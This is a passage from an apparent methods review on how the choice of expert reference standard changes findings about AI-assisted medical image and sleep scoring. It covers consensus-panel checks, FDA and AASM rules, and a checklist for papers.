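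| Labels | Images | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | all 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel, grade 1 left out | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Repository | the same 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Repository | the 23 that the panel put in grade 1 | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Panel, grade 1 counted as "no" | all 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, grade 1 counted as "yes" | all 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the two sets of labels give almost the same result. The main analysis therefore lost its significant gain mostly because it dropped the 23 doubtful images, where the AI had seemed to help most. Having fewer images also made any effect harder to detect, and the confidence interval (0.93 to 1.45) includes the repository's estimate of 1.23. The last two rows are a more direct test of the labels because they keep all 50 images, and the AI did not help significantly in either.

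The students' changes of mind show the same pattern. By the repository's labels, students corrected 184 wrong decisions after seeing the AI's answer and changed 59 right ones to wrong. The 23 doubtful images accounted for 90 of the net gain of 125 correct decisions. By the panel's labels, students corrected 61 decisions on the clear images and changed 40 from right to wrong, a small gain that just reached significance (p = 0.046). The AI may therefore have helped slightly on images where the panel could give a definite answer.

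The data do not show that the AI and the repository shared errors, particularly missed disease, as the researchers had suspected. Students would have earned credit for repeating such errors. The panel changed the grade category of 28 images, and the AI agreed with the repository on 61% of these, compared with 82% of the rest. The AI had already answered "yes" on three of the five images that the panel changed from "no" to "yes". Because the researchers set the AI's mix of errors when they chose the images, the study also cannot show whether the AI and the repository tend to make the same kinds of errors in general.

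The AI matched the repository's label on 15 of the 23 doubtful images. When an X-ray gives no clear answer, following an assistant that usually matches the repository raises a student's score, even if the student reads the image no better. Event scoring also has many unclear cases, and much of the gain in the arousal study came from events on which the two references disagree.

### How the doubtful cases changed other findings

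The handling of grade 1 also changed the kind of mistake the students appeared to make. Baltay and colleagues counted how often students ended up agreeing with a wrong answer from the AI. With grade 1 left out, all of these cases were missed disease, because the AI had raised no false alarms on the six remaining healthy knees. With grade 1 counted as "no", 247 of 354 were false alarms. With grade 1 counted as "yes", all 533 were missed disease. A hospital deciding whether to warn staff about missed disease or false alarms would therefore get opposite advice from the same student decisions, depending on how grade 1 was handled.

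The choice of reference also changed the link between personality and accuracy. More extraverted students were less accurate under the repository's labels, and this association remained significant after correction for testing several traits. The association reversed direction and was no longer significant under the panel's labels. The researchers present this as a warning about small studies and draw no conclusion about personality from it.

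The panel is not clearly a better reference than the repository. Before discussion, its Fleiss' kappa was 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question. It gave higher grades than the repository on average, and in discussion it sometimes gave different final grades to images with identical individual ratings. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that their conclusions changed between the two expert references, not that they corrected the repository.

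### Sixteen technologists and a reference of their own making

Holm and colleagues at Reykjavik University ran a sleep-staging experiment in which the reference was the majority vote of the 16 participants' unaided scorings. One human scorer supplied all the suggestions. Accuracy was higher with correct suggestions, which the researchers take as strong evidence that decision support can improve scoring.

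Over whole sessions, however, the suggestions, including the incorrect ones, did not improve agreement with the reference. On the less familiar home device, technologists matched the reference on 78.3% of epochs in sessions with suggestions, which appeared on half of the epochs, and on 81.5% in sessions without them (p = 0.006). On the standard recording, the difference was not significant.

Selection also explains part of the gain from correct suggestions and part of the drop with wrong ones. Epochs on which the source scorer and the majority agree tend to be easy, so technologists would probably have scored above their usual average on them without help. Comparing the same epochs with and without a suggestion would remove this bias.

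Holm and colleagues estimate that suggestions could save 17 minutes on a night that takes two hours to score. They based this on the difference in scoring time between epochs with correct suggestions, about 1.9 seconds each, and epochs with incorrect ones, 2.2 seconds. Unaided scoring took about 2.0 seconds per epoch, so even suggestions that were always correct would save only about six minutes.

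The researchers could instead have used the source scorer's own record as the reference. Four-fifths of the suggestions would then have been correct by design, a larger share than by the participants' vote. Anyone who followed the suggestions more often would have scored better. Holm and colleagues had sound reasons for preferring the vote, but the size of the measured benefit of assistance depends on that choice.

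The experiment also provides little evidence about how scorers respond to a real model's errors, since none of the suggestions came from a model. Technologists' accuracy did not differ significantly between suggestions labelled human and those labelled AI.

### Three technologists and an existing panel

A smaller Reykjavik study used real software and took existing scorings by ten experts as its reference. Holm's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that three technologists scored ten of the Sleep Revolution nights. On some nights, they reviewed every epoch of a standard automatic scoring, as they would in a clinic. On the others, a different program staged the night and flagged the epochs with uncertain staging, and the technologists reviewed only those.

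| Technologist | Kappa, full review | Kappa, flagged epochs only reviewed | Kappa on flagged epochs, full review | Kappa on flagged epochs, flags shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, experienced | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2, experienced | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 3, less experienced | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Flagging saved time. The two experienced technologists swapped methods from night to night, and the one using flags finished about 16 minutes sooner on one set of nights and 4 minutes sooner on the other. The less experienced technologist averaged 111 minutes with full review and 46 minutes with flags, but on different nights.

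Holm concludes that the tool speeds up scoring and improves agreement. The time saving looks solid for the less experienced technologist, but the evidence on agreement is mixed, since only one of the three scorers clearly agreed more with the panel over whole nights. The three kappas were closer together with flags (0.80 to 0.86) than without them (0.72 to 0.87), partly because most labels in the flagged condition came straight from the program and no one reviewed them.

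Skipping the unflagged epochs may have lowered Technologist 3's agreement. It rose by 0.17 on flagged epochs but fell by 0.04 over whole nights, so it must have fallen on the epochs that the program had labelled with confidence. Holm suspects that the nights with flags were harder. Alternatively, the technologist might have corrected some of the program's confident mistakes had they reviewed those epochs. We cannot separate the two explanations because each technologist scored each night only one way.

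In interviews, two of the three technologists worried that the suggested stage had influenced their own choice. Holm could test this by having the same technologists score the same nights again without suggestions, then comparing their two sets of scores on the epochs where the program and the panel disagree.

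## Checking the consensus and reporting how it was made

Kraft and colleagues and the knee X-ray researchers each had two references, so they could see how much their conclusions depended on which one they used. Most studies have only one, but researchers can build several from a panel's original marks and compare the results with little extra work. The four checks below use this approach, and a study that fails any of them should not claim a single correct answer.

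### Agreement before discussion

The first check measures agreement between the raters' original, independent marks, separately for each event type or sleep stage. Agreement after discussion can't replace this check. In the chest X-ray study, Duggan and colleagues found that the radiologists within a panel settled 88% of their disagreements in two rounds of written comments, but the two panels often settled on different answers. On one image, some readers noticed a possible collapsed lung, and after discussion one panel marked it "present" and the other "absent".

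No single kappa value can serve as a cut-off, because kappa depends on how rare the event is. It is more useful to check how many of the places that anyone marked were marked by a majority. For arousals in the Sleep Revolution recordings, at least half of the ten experts agreed on only a third of such places. A study with agreement this low should not call its reference "the correct arousals", but it can still report whether AI moves people's scoring towards the panel's. Agreement was much higher for sleep stages, with at least three of the five Dreem scorers agreeing on about 97% of epochs.

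### Splitting the panel in two

In a split-panel test, researchers divide the raters into two halves, build a reference from each half by the same procedure, and compare the two references. Six raters can form two groups of three in ten ways, and researchers can use a computer to test all ten. At least one split should keep raters from the same laboratory together, because mixing them spreads their shared habits over both halves and makes the references more alike.

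Duggan and colleagues planned their study with two separate panels from the start. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two single readers and between the two panels under three ways of merging.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any one reader is enough | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
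| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion made the two panels agree more about fractures and fluid. It made them agree slightly less about nodules because one panel preferred to leave doubtful nodules undecided. That panel reported 25 to 66 more positive images than the other for every finding except fractures. Discussion within each panel therefore left a difference between them that neither could have detected alone.

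Half a panel is less reliable than the whole, so comparing two halves somewhat underestimates the full panel's reliability. For counts such as arousals per hour, the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the two halves' averages have an intraclass correlation of 0.80, the formula gives 2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80) = 0.89 for the full panel.

Researchers should also run the study's main analysis against each half's labels. If, in several of the ten splits, assistance improves scoring when judged by one half's labels but has no effect or makes scoring worse when judged by the other's, the study has no single result to report. A kappa of 0.6 between the halves matters less if the benefit is about the same size in every split.

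### Removing each rater in turn

The third check is whether the result depends on one person. Berthomier and colleagues applied it to seven scorings of four nights, six by experts and one by software. Kappa among all seven was 0.79. Leaving out one scoring at a time gave values from 0.78 to 0.81, and the highest came from leaving out the software.

The researchers then replaced the software's labels with random ones, and kappa fell to between 0.56 and 0.58. That is still "moderate" agreement by the usual convention, even though one of the seven raters was now random. Seven raters form 21 pairs, and 15 of them do not include the random rater, so the panel's kappa is roughly 15 × 0.81 / 21 = 0.58. A single kappa for the whole panel can therefore look acceptable even if one rater's labels are useless. Removing that rater raises kappa by more than 0.2, which makes the problem easy to notice.

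A rater who disagrees with the others may be careless, or may be the only one who does not share a mistaken convention. The final reference should keep all the raters unless someone has checked the signal and determined which is the case. Removing a rater just because doing so raises kappa would repeat the problem with the Dreem labels.

Researchers should also rebuild the reference leaving out one rater at a time, and repeat the main analysis each time. If the conclusion holds only when one particular person is on the panel, the study in effect has a single-expert reference.

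One rater can also have a large influence on which material is included. In Berthomier and colleagues' study, the six experts labelled 38 epochs as unreadable. One expert labelled 33 of these, and no two experts chose the same epoch. The researchers excluded all 76 epochs that any expert or the software had called unreadable, so one expert accounted for about two-fifths of the exclusions. The exclusions were under 2% of the material, but the share could be much larger in a study of restless patients.

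### Changing the vote threshold

The fourth check repeats the merge with more and fewer votes required. When Berthomier and colleagues required three of six experts to agree, only 0.4% of epochs lacked the required votes and another 3.7% were tied. Requiring all six to agree removed 31% of epochs. The losses were mostly in the difficult stages, and only 33 of the 2,959 remaining epochs were N1.

The number of arousals in the reference depends on how many expert votes the threshold requires. On the Sleep Revolution nights, accepting any one expert's mark would give about 306 arousals per night, three times as many as requiring five votes. A team that chose its threshold in advance should keep the result at that threshold as the main one and show the results at other thresholds beside it. If assistance helps at three votes out of five but not at two or four, the team should report that the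 benefit depends on how strictly an arousal is defined.

A consensus can also lose something that every rater saw. Berthomier and colleagues noticed that all their experts scored short interruptions in REM sleep but put them in different places, so no single interruption had enough votes to enter the consensus. Researchers can check for this by comparing nightly totals, such as the number of stage changes, in the merged record with those in each rater's own record. If the merged total lies outside the raters' range, the study should not use the merged record for that measure.

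### Slips and defensible disagreements

A failed check shows that the raters disagree, but not why. Some disagreements are slips, which a rater corrects once they are pointed out. Others remain because competent experts judge borderline events differently.

Duggan and colleagues' panels had both kinds of disagreement. Readers had often overlooked a fracture, and in one panel every disputed fracture ended as "present". One reader measured a heart's width against the chest and convinced two colleagues that it was enlarged. Disputes over fluid in the lungs were mostly about how much was enough to count, and they were harder to resolve. This difference also explains the pattern in the table. Accepting any one reader's mark helps for fractures because it recovers what the others missed, but it makes agreement on cloudy areas much worse because it brings every reader's personal threshold into the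 reference.

A sleep panel could separate slips from real disagreements by showing raters disputed stretches again, without revealing who had marked what. It should include some stretches that nobody marked, since people may accept a suggestion merely because they were asked. Suppose a rater left out 40 arousals that most colleagues marked, and accepts 30 of them on a second look. If the same rater accepts only 4 of 40 unmarked stretches, most of the 30 were probably slips. If the rater accepts 20 of the 40, the second look mainly measures willingness to agree.

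Slips and defensible disagreements need different records. For a slip, the reference should carry the corrected label, and the file should include the original mark and who corrected it. For a defensible disagreement, the reference should include every rater's vote and, if possible, the part of the rule they disagreed about. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing an AI with the settled label for slips, and showing where its output falls within the range of clinicians' judgments for defensible disagreements. They also recommend reporting results separately for agreed and disputed cases and stating whether another defensible label would change the conclusion.

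Written guidelines do not always make experts agree. In an audit of 124 urology consultations described by Abou Mrad and colleagues, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose judgment served as the reference.

### Looking for errors that every rater makes

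A panel can pass all four checks and still be wrong, because none of them can reveal an error that every rater makes. Evidence of such an error has to come from outside the panel.

The simplest check is to have an outside expert do a blinded review of a random sample of the epochs on which the panel was unanimous. The sample must be fairly large, because if the reviewer finds no errors in n epochs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 48 epochs that is 6%, and for 300 epochs it is 1%. In a night with 850 unmarked epochs, even 1% would mean eight or nine missed arousals.

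Software can check the measurable parts of the scoring manual. Leg movements are a good candidate because the manual gives their length, spacing and minimum number as figures. Hardarson (2026) extended the idea to sleep staging by writing the AASM's rules as computer code that attaches a written reason to every epoch, and compared the output with the majority vote of ten scorers on 50 recordings. The most useful epochs for finding shared errors are those where all ten scorers agree and the code differs. Someone can read the code's reason and decide whether the code or the scorers departed from the manual. The programmer still has to turn words such as "abrupt" into numbers, and if the programmer tunes those numbers until the code matches the panel, the check is no longer independent of the panel.

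### Diagnoses and outcomes as anchors

An external anchor is information about the patient that the raters did not use, such as a diagnosis made by another method or a later illness. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a 2026 review, included studies whose reference was a clinician's reading of the same heart tracing, and others whose reference was heart ultrasound or angiography. A model that repeats clinicians' reading errors can score perfectly against their readings but not against ultrasound or angiography.

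The best-known case in event scoring is SCORE-AI, software for reading routine EEGs that its developers presented in *JAMA Neurology* in 2023. One of its test sets contained 100 EEGs read by 11 experts. Another contained 60 EEGs with an external reference from video-EEG recordings of the patients' usual attacks. These recordings show whether the attacks are epileptic, regardless of how anyone interpreted the spikes in the routine EEG. SCORE-AI was right about 53 of these 60 patients (88.3%, confidence interval 79% to 95%), and human experts did about as well.

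The result supports how SCORE-AI sorts patients, but it doesn't confirm each spike it might mark. A reader who mistook a harmless sharp wave for a spike in a patient with epilepsy would still get the diagnosis right. Nightly counts have the same weakness, because later outcomes can't show whether the marks behind a correct count were in the right places.

Outcomes can show which of two references ranks patients better. Random differences between scorers weaken the link between a count and an outcome:

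observed correlation = true correlation × √ICC

Suppose that arousals per hour have a true correlation of 0.40 with some later health measure. With the Sleep Revolution scorers' ICC of 0.59, one scorer's counts would have a correlation of 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.31. Averaging ten scorers raises the ICC to 0.94 and the correlation to 0.39. But with 50 patients, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.13, so the test could not reliably detect the difference. Detecting it would take thousands of nights, which a panel can seldom score. The test also cannot detect a bias that multiplies every patient's count by the same factor, because a scorer who counts 30% too many arousals in everyone gets the same correlation.

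Researchers can learn more about disputed events from a signal the raters never saw, provided they pool many such events. Heart rate usually jumps during an arousal, so a team could hide the heart channel from the raters and later compare the average jump at accepted arousals, disputed marks and random points in sleep. If the jump is nearly the same at disputed marks as at accepted arousals, the panel may be too strict. A jump at one disputed mark is weak evidence because heart rate varies for many other reasons. Even the average can't establish that disputed events meet the manual's definition of an arousal, since a brief disturbance can raise the heart rate without meeting it.

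### What published studies disclose

Many studies disclose too little for a reader to judge any of this. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) examined the published evidence for 36 eye-imaging products with regulatory approval in Europe, Australia or the United States and found 167 datasets used to test diagnostic accuracy.

| Graders who labelled the dataset | Datasets | Share |
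|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
| Not stated | 54 | 32% |

Most studies described the graders, but often only by profession or with a word such as "experienced". Some single-grader studies used a second opinion only where the product and the grader disagreed. Statisticians reject this method, known as discrepant analysis. A few studies took the reference from a clinical eye examination or a fuller set of photographs, which come closer to an external anchor.

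### Reporting rules and regulation in 2026

STARD-AI is the main reporting guideline for studies of this kind. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents it as a minimum set of criteria. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline, it has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four revise items in the 2015 STARD statement. The 2015 statement already instructed authors to describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, to justify the choice, and to state whether the people who applied it knew the test's results. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), STARD-AI puts more emphasis on where datasets come from and how people annotated them. These rules concern disclosure, so a study whose only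 rater corrected the AI's own draft can comply by reporting that it did so.

The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, goes into more detail in a draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices. It defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about a patient or record. A manufacturer whose reference comes from clinicians should submit:

- the grading protocol and the data that the clinicians saw
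- their number and qualifications, and who was blinded to what
- the method for settling disagreements, and for handling equivocal or missing results
- the uncertainty in the reference
- the variability between clinicians, and whether it is within accepted standards for the task

FDA also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions, and that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. The passage on independence does not cover whether the same clinicians may label both sets, so a manufacturer could follow it and still use the same scorers for both. The test of "accepted standards" is also weak for arousals, because experts usually agree poorly on them.

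The guidance is not binding, and the final version is on the FDA's B-list, the lower-priority part of its publication agenda. The agency has finalized a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on updates that a manufacturer plans in advance. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that it calls for a justified reference standard and test data that developers cannot access. They also recommend following a distinction in FDA's older statistical guidance: when clinicians' ratings are a comparison but not a reference standard, a study should report positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. Many event-scoring studies would describe their results more accurately if they used those terms.

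According to DHInsights, a 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI considers whether a device should match "a median clinician in practice" or a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care. The choice matters for sleep scoring because software can match the median scorer and still fall well short of a consensus.

The AASM now runs its own test of scoring software. AASM's *Autoscoring Certification Program* reports that certification opened in April 2026 and covers sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and leg movements. The test compares software with the labels of 14 registered technologists on more than 140 sleep studies of real patients. A certificate lasts three years. In October 2026, EnsoData's EnsoSleep became the first product certified in all four areas. AASM's *Full PSG Autoscoring Certification Program* adds that the recordings come from several accredited laboratories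 and that the software must work on raw, unscored nights, so its input contains no earlier human marks.

An independent test on recordings from several sites is an improvement on a manufacturer's own figures. But the program's public page does not specify the level of agreement a product must reach or how the AASM combines the technologists' marks. A buyer therefore can't tell whether "comparable to manual scoring" means as good as the average technologist, the weakest one or the consensus.

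The panels may also share conventions. For the earlier pilot, which covered only sleep stages, the AASM used nine technologists and two physicians, several of whom also set the answers for its online test of scorers. Descriptions of that test's panel differ too. The AASM help page lists a technologist, an educator and a physician, who discuss any record they don't initially agree on, while Tripathi and colleagues report five members. The panel may have changed over time, but a paper that cites "the AASM gold standard" should state which panel it means and when that panel scored the data.

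### Ten things to find in a paper

1. The number of raters who scored each recording, as opposed to the number who worked on the whole dataset.
2. The raters' laboratories and experience, and any joint training.
3. The edition of the scoring manual, the optional rules, and any written decisions on cases that the manual leaves open.
4. Everything the raters could see, including earlier sleep stages, clinical labels and automatic drafts.
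5. Any rater who also labelled training data, helped to build the software or took part as a participant.
6. Agreement on the original marks, before discussion, for each event type or stage.
7. The full merging rule, with its time window, vote threshold and treatment of ties, and the date when the researchers fixed it.
8. The number of disputed or excluded stretches, and which disputes were slips and which were defensible.
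9. The main result against each half of the panel, without each rater and at other vote thresholds, with no one's own vote in the consensus that scores them.
10. At least one check from outside the panel, such as a blinded review of unanimous stretches or a diagnosis by another method, with the number of errors it found.
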